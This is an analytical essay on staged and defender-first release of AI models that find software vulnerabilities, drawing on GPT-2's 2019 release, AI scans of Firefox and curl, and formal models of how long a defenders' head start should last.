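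Based on counts by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, about 7.5 percent of the domains whose owners run their own servers had post-quantum key agreement in March 2026. The growth rate $k$ would have to be about 6.5 per year for that share to reach 50 percent within 140 days, which was defenders' lead on exploits from known flaws in 2026. That is between six and seven times the rate in Cloudflare's traffic since the start of 2025. An AI agent could probably add post-quantum key agreement to any one of those servers in an afternoon, but the owner would first have to approve it.

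## Whether preparing for a weaker model protects against a stronger one

Releasing a weaker model first helps only if what people do in response also works against the stronger model that follows. A patch does, because it removes the flaw no matter which model found it. But a detector may stop working if it relies on mistakes that only weaker models make, and a hospital that postpones an update because no current model can exploit the flaw may be exposed when a stronger model can.

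### GPT-2 in four sizes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It published only the smallest version. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. An account of the next nine months comes from Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They give each version's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

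| Month in 2019 | Size of the released model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a detector |

Between release stages, four research groups studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas examined whether detectors still worked after further training on a specialized subject. The Middlebury Institute trained the model further on four collections of extremist writing. It quickly began producing text that expressed each ideology, and an existing detector called GROVER missed most of that text.

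Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. Readers rated hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75 percent, similar to real *New York Times* articles. In a second test, which used stories that were not hand-picked, the 774-million version, released in August, differed less from the largest version, released in November, than from the 355-million version. Anyone who had studied the August model therefore had a good idea of how credible the November model's stories would be.

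OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no significant attempts. The staged release explains little of this, because OpenAI wasn't the only one with such a model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish the result after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a full-size replica in August, partly to show that it was feasible, which cut OpenAI's lead on the largest model from nine months to six. The likelier reason for the lack of attempts is that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages.

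### Whether the detectors carried over

OpenAI's simplest detector looked at which words and pairs of words a text contained. It was right 88 percent of the time on text from the smallest version but only 74 percent on text from the largest, where guessing would be right half the time. A better detector, which used a language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95 percent on the largest version's text. Solaiman and colleagues then trained this kind of detector on text from one size and tested it on text from another:

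| Size that wrote the training text | Accuracy on text from the 124-million version | Accuracy on text from the 1.5-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| 774 million | 98.4% | 95.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 96.9% | 96.0% |

A detector trained only on the smallest model's text misclassified about one in five texts when tested on the largest model, five times as many as a detector trained on the largest model's text. Detectors trained on text from a model just one size smaller were almost as accurate. But defenders didn't have to rely on smaller models' text, because OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May. Those early samples of the largest model's text contributed more to the detectors that worked in November than six months of work with the weaker model did.

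Even a detector that is 95 percent accurate can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose GPT-2 writes 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of GPT-2's posts and 5 percent of people's posts. It flags 95 posts by GPT-2 and 495 by people, so people wrote 84 percent of the posts it flags. Solaiman and colleagues expected machine-written text to become harder to recognize. They recommended that platforms also look at how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address, neither of which depends on how well the model writes.

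Detection got much harder with later models. In January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published a new detector that caught only 26 percent of the AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult test and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human ones. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

A developer also has to control when the later stages of a release happen. Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

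### Iterative deployment

OpenAI later made gradual release a general policy, which it called *iterative deployment*. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to see what AI does, try it themselves and write rules for it. The developer also learns from real users, who find uses and abuses that its staff did not foresee. If each step is modest, most mistakes will be too, and people can correct them before the next step. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company handled GPT-2, a weak model, with exceptional caution as practice, because it then expected the most powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. By 2025 it expected a series of improvements instead, with people learning from each system how to handle the next.

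Experience with a weak model can mislead defenders if the next one is much better. This happened to software maintainers in 2025 and 2026. Mozilla had tried searching Firefox's code with earlier models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but too many of the reported flaws weren't real. Other open-source projects were receiving so many worthless AI-written reports that ignoring them seemed sensible. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the reports then became very good within a few months. A maintainer who was still ignoring AI reports in April 2026 was missing warnings about real flaws.

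But Mozilla's experience also supports OpenAI's argument. In February, after fixing a first set of flaws that Anthropic had sent, Mozilla's engineers built their own search system around the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy of the model searched one file for a flaw and had to produce a test that triggered it, which eliminated most speculative reports. The engineers then automated related tasks, such as removing duplicates and tracking each flaw until its fix shipped. When they got Mythos Preview, they could swap it into the same system. Opus 4.6 had found only a small part of what Mythos would find, but it had given the engineers a reason and a chance to build the system they needed to handle those flaws.

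Releasing a weaker model first may help an organization more by improving its routines than by adding to its list of known problems. It also works best when the increase in capability between releases is small, which is when the stronger model is least alarming. A developer that already has all the versions can release them in small steps from weak to very strong, as OpenAI did in 2019. With successive generations, nobody knows how large the next step will be until the model exists. Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6.

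### A program with 1,000 flaws

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws. The weaker model can find 300 of them, and the stronger model can find 800, including those 300. The developer releases the weaker model first, and defenders do everything right. They find all 300 and fix them, and every user installs the fixes. When the stronger model comes out, an attacker can still use it to find

$$800 - 300 = 500$$

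flaws. If the weaker model's finds are not a subset of the stronger one's, the result is a little worse. With 300 and 800 flaws drawn at random from the same 1,000, the two models would have about 240 in common, and 560 would remain.

Fixing the 300 flaws left attackers nothing to find while they had only the weaker model. Once they have the stronger one, an attacker who searches at random needs about 1.6 times as long to find a first flaw, because 500 remain instead of 800. Breaking into a browser usually takes at least two flaws, one to run code inside the compartment that displays a web page and another to get out of it. If the fixes removed three eighths of each kind, the number of possible pairs would fall to about 39 percent of the original. However, thousands of pairs would remain, and an attacker needs only one.

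If maintainers can fix 50 flaws a month, starting early leaves them ten months of work instead of sixteen when the stronger model appears. This shortens $D(c)$, the time defenders need, but it doesn't make the program safe on that day.

Releasing the stronger model to defenders first would do more for this program, since they could fix all 800 before attackers got the model. At the same pace, that would take sixteen months. The remaining 200 flaws would still be there when the next model came out.

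### Whether flaws run out

The toy program never gains new flaws, so with enough effort it would run out of them. Researchers disagreed for years about whether real software behaves this way. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked at how often people reported flaws in particular versions of operating systems as those versions aged. If flaws were running out, reports should have become rarer. *The Oracle's Gambit* summarizes his result as no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software substantially better. Rescorla also pointed out that fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if a criminal would otherwise have found the same one. That is unlikely if there are very many flaws, but publishing the flaw tells every criminal about it.

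Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, over seven and a half years, and separated flaws in the original code from flaws in code added later. Reports of the old flaws became significantly rarer, but slowly. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. This suggests that code can improve if people keep searching it for flaws and add nothing new. But OpenBSD's developers kept adding code, and 38 percent of the flaws reported over the whole period were in these additions, so they were introducing new flaws while fixing old ones.

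How often two parties find the same flaw depends on who is looking. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND obtained data on more than 200 secret exploits. The underlying flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws from public records on browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. The two results can both be right, because RAND's exploits came from specialists who chose flaws that others would miss, while many people compete for the rewards that browser makers pay. If a defender fixes 300 flaws, outsiders would have found about 17 of them within a year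 at RAND's rate, and 45 to 60 at the rate in *Taking Stock*.

AI probably raises rediscovery rates. Two people who run the same model on the same file with similar instructions are more likely to find the same flaw than two specialists with different habits. *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that AI lets many parties find a flaw independently and cheaply, as seems to have happened with PHP2Shell. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a review of the flaws that Anthropic had found and disclosed, counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Rediscovery makes each fix more valuable, because an attacker is more likely to have found the flaw if it had been left open, but it also makes delay more dangerous.

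Overlap also gives a way to estimate how many flaws are left. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and have $m$ in common, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Biologists use this formula to count fish. In the toy program, if the searches were independent and had 240 flaws in common, the formula would give $300 \times 800 / 240 = 1{,}000$, the correct total. But if the stronger model finds everything the weaker one did, $m$ is 300 and the estimate drops to 800, which leaves out the 200 flaws that neither model can find. Two AI models that learned from much the same code are hardly independent, so a second scan that finds mostly the same flaws as the first is weak evidence of what a better model would find.

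### When more searching favors defense

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, in some conflicts the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, and finding software flaws is one of their examples.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability $p$, independently of the other, and defenders fix whatever they find before attackers can use it. Out of $N$ flaws, attackers can then use the ones that they have found and defenders have missed:

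$$A = N\,p\,(1-p).$$

With 1,000 flaws, $A$, the number that attackers find and defenders miss, is 90 when each side finds 10 percent of them. It peaks at 250 when each finds half, falls to 160 at 80 percent, and is only about 10 at 99 percent. If AI improves both sides equally, defenders become worse off until each side finds half the flaws, and better off after that.

It's a good argument for expecting defenders to win eventually, but it doesn't show when. Ten flaws are plenty for an attacker, and each side would have to find more than 99.9 percent of the flaws to get the expected number below one. The calculation also assumes that users install fixes immediately and that nobody writes new flaws, and neither is true. But if both sides use the same model and find the same flaws, defenders do better than the formula suggests, provided they search first.

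### Three rounds with Firefox

Firefox is the best public test so far, because several models have searched it for vulnerabilities within a year. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the first, and in two weeks it found 22, of which Mozilla rated 14 high severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). Mozilla had fixed only about five times that many high-severity flaws in all of 2025. Including ordinary bugs, Anthropic sent 112 reports, which led to more than 100 fixes (Axios, 2026, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*).

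Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April, about twelve times the earlier 22. Of these, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some were 15 or 20 years old and had survived years of fuzzing. If Mythos could also have found the earlier 22, fixing them first removed about 7.5 percent of what it could find, far less than the 37.5 percent in the toy example.

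The comparison somewhat overstates Mythos's advantage. Mozilla credits its improved search system as well as the better model, and the second search covered more of the browser. Opus 4.6 also found more flaws once Mozilla's own engineers were running it. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. The company said more bugs remained.

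Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks preparing for a weaker model can protect against a stronger one. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him as saying that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla was optimistic because Mythos had found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Attackers used to benefit from bugs that machines couldn't easily find but a skilled person could find with months of work, and AI was closing that gap.

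Six months later, Firefox still had many serious flaws. On November 5, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. That is fewer than half of Mythos's 180, even though GPT-6 Cyber is a newer and very strong model, so serious flaws may be getting scarcer. But Mozilla had been searching with the best available models the whole time, and these 81 flaws had either survived that search or entered the code since April. The counts don't show how many were old and how many were new, or how hard OpenAI looked.

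Mozilla's own totals are also inconclusive, because neither its CVE counts nor its fixes per version are comparable with those from the spring. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws with CVE numbers, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In April, Mozilla had grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVE numbers. It now gives each internally found memory error its own advisory, and it has released new versions more often since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

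GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than anyone had thought. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), it built working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built them for 166 with the same tools. When maintainers have too many reports, a natural rule is to start with the flaws that somebody can exploit. A Linux team that had fixed only what Sol could exploit would have left at least 782 flaws open to GPT-6 Cyber.

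Mozilla uses a more robust rule. Its engineers rate a memory error as high severity if it crashes the browser in certain ways. They don't try to build an exploit first, and they assume that any such error could be exploited with enough effort. They adopted the rule partly to save time, but it also leaves them less to reconsider when a model that is better at attacking appears.

### curl

In curl, a small tool and library for transferring data over the internet, Mythos found almost nothing serious. *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), a post on the blog of curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, describes the scan he received on May 6. Mythos had searched 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Mythos also found about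 twenty other bugs. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing.

Stenberg also gives another explanation, which is that curl's developers had already fixed the easy flaws. Over the previous eight to ten months, they had scanned the code with several AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. Those scans led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. This is the most encouraging case on record for weaker-first release, since preparation with publicly available tools seems to have left a restricted, stronger model little to find. But curl is unusually well suited to such preparation because it's much smaller than Firefox, people had been testing it for decades, and Stenberg works on it full-time.

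Even so, researchers using other AI tools were still finding flaws in curl after Mythos had found one. By the end of May, the curl team was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. A single scan evidently doesn't find every flaw the model is able to find, let alone every flaw in the code.

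The next large scan came in November from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects. Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model the service uses. OSS-Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the other four weren't bugs, and the patch proposed in the fourth would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so more than five might have counted under the old rules.

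By then, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May. By count, curl wasn't running out of flaws. But as of late May its most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023, and many of the November finds were problems no user had ever run into. Dangerous flaws seem to have become rare while trivial ones kept turning up. If so, the number of flaws a new model finds is a poor measure of how much the earlier work achieved. Stenberg was already wondering whether to stay in the program.

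New code can also add flaws. The curl team made more than 200 bug fixes in a little over three weeks that autumn, and any of them could have introduced a mistake. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as it arrives. If the checks work, Firefox would become more like the toy program, which has a fixed set of flaws, at least for the kinds of flaws the current model can find.

### Protection that works against any model

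Some defenses don't require anyone to find each flaw first. In recent years, researchers had escaped from Firefox's protected compartments several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla froze the templates in the privileged part of the browser so that nobody could alter them, rather than fixing each route separately. It made this change without knowing that Mythos would exist. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches in 2026, they saw many attempts at this kind of escape, all stopped by the frozen templates.

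Another of Firefox's protections, RLBox, puts libraries from other developers in a compartment of their own to keep a flaw in one of them from reaching the rest of the browser. The manufacturer of the hypothetical hospital scanner could do something similar with its image library, so that a malformed file would do much less harm. The AI search did find a gap in the code that checks values as they leave the RLBox compartment, but checking the compartment's boundary thoroughly is still a smaller job than finding every flaw in every library inside it.

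Memory-safe languages such as Rust would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about 17 percent. That share is low partly because curl's developers had already built limits into its C code, such as maximum buffer sizes.

*Formal verification* gives the strongest protection. A programmer, or now an AI model, states a property in mathematical language and writes a proof that the code always has it. A small, trusted program then checks every step of the proof. In the scanner example, the property might be that for any image file up to a certain size, the decoder writes only inside the memory set aside for it. Testing can't establish this, because even a file of 100 bytes has $256^{100}$ possible contents, far more than any computer could try. A proof covers all of them, so if it is correct and its assumptions hold, even a stronger model can't find a file within the size limit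 that makes the decoder write outside that memory.

Some evidence suggests that software proved correct can withstand a determined search for bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine code. They found more than 325 bugs in ordinary compilers. They found no wrong translations in the part of the CompCert compiler that its developers had proved correct, despite testing it for about six years of processor time.

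Until recently, such proofs took too much work for almost anyone to produce. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, work that Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first, because faulty code can't be proven correct. A proof from today's model would hold just as well against a much stronger one, so proofs are one of the few defenses that can be built while models are weaker and won't need to be redone when stronger ones arrive.

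The proofs rule out only some kinds of error, and only under certain conditions. Claude proved that test programs built with a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. A real product may run several tasks at once or accept larger files. A program without memory errors can also still show one patient's scans to another. To rule that out, someone would have to write down who may see what and separately prove that the program follows those rules, and that proof wouldn't catch a mistake in the rules themselves.

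Attackers can also exploit flaws that the proof doesn't cover. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Similarly, a proof that a cryptographic library implements RSA correctly doesn't protect against a weakness in RSA itself. When maintainers change the code, they have to repair the proof.

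## What formal models say about when a head start helps

Patches, migrations and proofs take time, so someone has to decide how much of a head start defenders get. Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI models could find software flaws, asking how long the finder of a flaw should keep it secret while the vendor prepares a patch. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) showed that the best deadline gives the vendor some time, but not unlimited time. In their model, a public body sets the deadline and the vendor decides when to release the patch. The vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so without pressure it usually takes longer than would be best for society.

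Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vendor can patch a flaw in 30 days if it hurries but takes 200 days if nobody presses it. While the flaw is secret, users lose $1,000 a day to the few attackers who find it on their own. Once it is public, they lose $20,000 a day until the patch comes out. Immediate publication then costs users $600,000, and secrecy without a deadline costs them $200,000. A 60-day deadline costs $60,000 if the vendor releases the patch on day 60. A 20-day deadline costs $220,000, because the flaw is public for ten days before the patch is ready. If AI makes secret flaws easier to find and raises the loss during secrecy to $5,000 a day, secrecy without a deadline costs $1 million and becomes the worst of the four choices.

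Publishing a patch also reveals to attackers where the flaw is. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) adds a hacker to the model, along with users who weigh the trouble of installing a patch. Publishing the patch can be the best policy only if the hacker can find new flaws easily. If flaws are hard to find, the patch reveals one the hacker might otherwise have missed, and anyone who doesn't install it is worse off. If flaws are easy to find, the hacker would attack anyway, and the patch at least protects the users who install it. AI makes flaws easier to find, so secrecy protects users less and the case for publishing patches is stronger.

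### A game with three players

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt and three colleagues, starts from Canann's result but gives the timing decision to the company that trains the AI model. The company first chooses how long the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it, up to 48 weeks. It can also give the model to both at once or to neither. The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws, and each week each of them can try one step on one flaw.

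The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch on 11 percent of machines each week, so full coverage takes another nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backward from the shipped patch. Each attempt's chance of success depends on which AI model the player has. Each use of a working exploit does damage in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched.

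The main results compare equal access with defender-only access. A welfare of −1 represents the damage from one week of attack on a completely unpatched population, and the figures also subtract a small amount for the defender's work.

| AI model each side has | Attack frequency | Defender's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 0.27 | −13.8 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 0.34 | −13.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker keeps Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | −9.5 |
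| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker gets it after 24 weeks | 0.27 | −9.7 |

If the frequency means attacks per week, equal access to better models raises the total over 48 weeks from about 13 attacks to about 16, while defenders gain very little. A 24-week head start brings attacks back to their level with GPT-4o and produces 93 percent of the welfare gain of a permanent lead. This 24-week (168-day) window is also the best one for Mythos Preview in this game, once the downside of delaying the release is included.

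### Why equal improvement favors the attacker

Landolt and colleagues attribute the result to the defender's longer process. A step that succeeds with probability $\kappa$ each week takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average, so the average time for a whole process is the sum of these terms. Applying this to their success rates for a single flaw, and leaving out attacks that start from the patch, gives the following averages:

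| AI model | Weeks until the defender ships a patch | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |

When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker's exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready. Installing the patch then takes another nine weeks, and in the game no AI model shortens that time. Going from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview makes the attacker 5.6 times faster but the defender's whole process, including installation, only 2.3 times faster.

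The defender's longer process only partly explains why the attacker gets ahead. With GPT-4o, the defender has more steps but still ships the patch slightly before the attacker is ready. The attacker later overtakes the defender partly because the estimated chance of building an exploit in a given week rises from 4 to 26 percent, while the chance of writing a patch rises proportionally less, from 9 to 31 percent. If AI had improved patching as much as exploitation, attacks might not have become more frequent.

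The game supports giving defenders a model before attackers, but not releasing weaker models first. Publishing one model after another gives both sides the same model each time, so the defender never has a better one than the attacker. However, the game covers only one release at a time, so it leaves out anything defenders learn or build with a weaker model, such as the search system Mozilla developed around Opus 4.6 and later used with Mythos Preview.

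### How much weight the 168 days can bear

The best window depends on how much holding the model back reduces welfare. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of this loss, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and used one for which an intermediate window is best. At that value, 24 weeks of delay reduce welfare by 1.2 units and bring a gain of 3.5. As the loss grows, the best window shrinks until immediate release is better.

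The number of flaws matters just as much. With one flaw, the best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks, and with two it is 24 weeks (168 days), because the defender can work on only one flaw at a time. Mozilla had 271 flaws to fix but also more than 100 people contributing code, so adding flaws to the calculation without adding workers would make the window far too long. The calculation also becomes impractical with more than a few flaws. The paper warns against reading the 168 days as a precise duration.

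The success rates are another weak point because no one has measured how often an AI model completes one of these steps in a week. The researchers instead had GPT-5.1, playing five roles including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, estimate the rates. It received benchmark results and the developers' reports in each role. The researchers then solved the game 150 times for each new release, using rates drawn from the spread of these estimates. Some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on the release. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it was 95 percent, with a median window of 12 weeks for a single flaw.

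This check is weaker than it looks, because five roles played by the same language model probably share many mistakes, and comparing their answers can't reveal an error they all make. The estimated speeds also seem too low. At 26 percent a week, Mythos Preview would need almost four weeks to build an exploit, yet in Anthropic's Firefox test it produced 181 exploits from several hundred attempts. If both sides are much faster than estimated at everything except installation, installation takes up most of the defender's time, and a head start has to be long enough to cover it.

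The game is more useful for showing which steps matter. When the researchers varied each success rate in turn, testing and writing patches affected the defender's welfare most, and the attacker's skill at working backward from a patch affected it least. Attacks derived from a patch disappeared once users installed it on at least 45 percent of all machines each week, which would complete the rollout in just over two weeks.

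Two simplifications partly offset each other. The defender can always see the attacker's progress, which no real hospital can, but the attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores expense. A more serious problem is the assumption that the attacker must keep using the old model until the window closes. In 2026 an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits from known flaws after about 140 days. For that kind of attack, the last four weeks of a 168-day window would have done little to hold attackers back, though the developer would still have paid for the delay.

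### When restriction delays the wrong people

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, models a situation in which attackers can get an equivalent of a withheld AI model elsewhere. It separates capable attackers, such as states and organized criminals, from opportunistic ones, who would use a dangerous model if it were easy to get but wouldn't search for one. Defenders without access also look for substitutes. They may be slower than capable attackers because they can't steal a model and may not be allowed to use a foreign one. Some also lack the hardware to run a substitute. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialized chips, far more than a small hospital has.

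The calculation assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of getting a substitute. If group $i$ gets substitutes at rate $\lambda_i$, the probability that it still has none after time $t$ is

$$e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

This is also how much an immediate release would add to the group's expected capability at time $t$, if full access counts as 1. Commey's illustrative rates of finding substitutes are 0.95 per year for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At one year, an immediate release would add 0.39 to the capable attackers' expected capability and 0.50 to the defenders'. Restriction therefore gives capable attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

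Release may still be the worse policy, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes and would gain nearly 1 unit of capability from it. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when capable attackers have it. Release then has a net benefit of 0.11 before counting the opportunists. If a unit of capability causes more than about a ninth as much harm when opportunists have it, restriction is better. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of open models and the fact that nobody can recall them, but it shows that counting fairly unskilled criminals can reverse the conclusion.

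Attackers may also find substitutes more slowly than defenders do. If attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, then after a year release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. At the other extreme, a state may already have an equally good model. Restriction then doesn't affect that state, and has to be justified by the misuse it prevents among everyone else.

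Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving it to defenders first and then publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them with hardly any. Each policy is best in some cases:

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
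| Defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on which values Commey allowed and aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, the share for permanent control rises to 32.3 percent. How the shares change with the level of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Permanent control is best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2 percent of those with the most. Safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile even though capable attackers can remove them, because they may still stop opportunists who don't know how.

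### The chance of finishing in time

A defender-first release protects a system only if its owner finishes securing it before attackers get a substitute for the model and before the developer makes the model public. Let $\tau$ be the time between the defender-first release and the public release. As in Commey's model, the time the owner needs and the time attackers need are random and independent, with constant rates $\mu$ and $\lambda$ respectively. The mean times are therefore $1/\mu$ and $1/\lambda$.

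The probability that the defender finishes in a very short interval $dt$ around time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}\,dt$. The probability that attackers still have no substitute at that time is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

$$P = \int_0^{\tau} \mu e^{-\mu t} e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

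The fraction in front is the chance that the defender beats the attackers if the developer never ends the window. The expression in parentheses accounts for the window's limited length.

Suppose deployment takes 63 days on average and a substitute takes 150. With a 63-day window, the defender has a 53 percent chance of finishing in time. With a 168-day window, the chance is 69 percent. The inputs are illustrative, though not arbitrary. Edgescan's mean repair time is 63 days, the same as the interval between the Mythos Preview announcement and the release of Fable 5, and 150 days is close to the lead on exploits from known flaws in 2026. The table adds some alternatives:

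| Mean time to deploy | Mean time to a substitute | 63-day window | 168-day window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 150 days | 53% | 69% | 70% |
| 180 days | 150 days | 24% | 40% | 45% |
| 31.5 days | 150 days | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 63 days | 300 days | 58% | 79% | 83% |

A defender who needs 180 days on average has only a 24 percent chance of success with the shorter window, and less than a 50 percent chance however long the developer waits. Halving a 63-day deployment time helps more than extending the window from 63 to 168 days. Developers may therefore do more good by funding the testing and installation of patches than by restricting access for a few more months.

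Assuming constant rates makes the result too pessimistic in one way. If attackers take 150 days on average to get a substitute, a constant rate gives them a 10 percent chance of getting one within 16 days. That may be reasonable for theft, which can happen at any time, but a rival laboratory needs months to train a model. If the substitute always arrived on day 150, the chances in the first row would rise to 63 and 91 percent.

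The assumption overstates how completely defenses are deployed, because it implies that almost no systems remain unprotected after a year. In the Qualys data for 2025, 9 percent of cases were still open by then. The formula also describes a single deployment. Suppose ten hospitals each need 63 days on average, work independently, and face the same attackers, who need 150 days on average. The chance that all ten finish before the attackers get a substitute is 33 percent, even with no limit on the window. Protecting a whole sector therefore requires a much longer lead than protecting a typical member of it.

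### Whether defenders use the time

In the calculations so far, defenders work as fast as they can. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a bank and an attacker search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker needs to find only one. The window gives the bank time to search before the attack begins, and how hard it searches depends on its *liability*, the share of the harm it would have to pay for.

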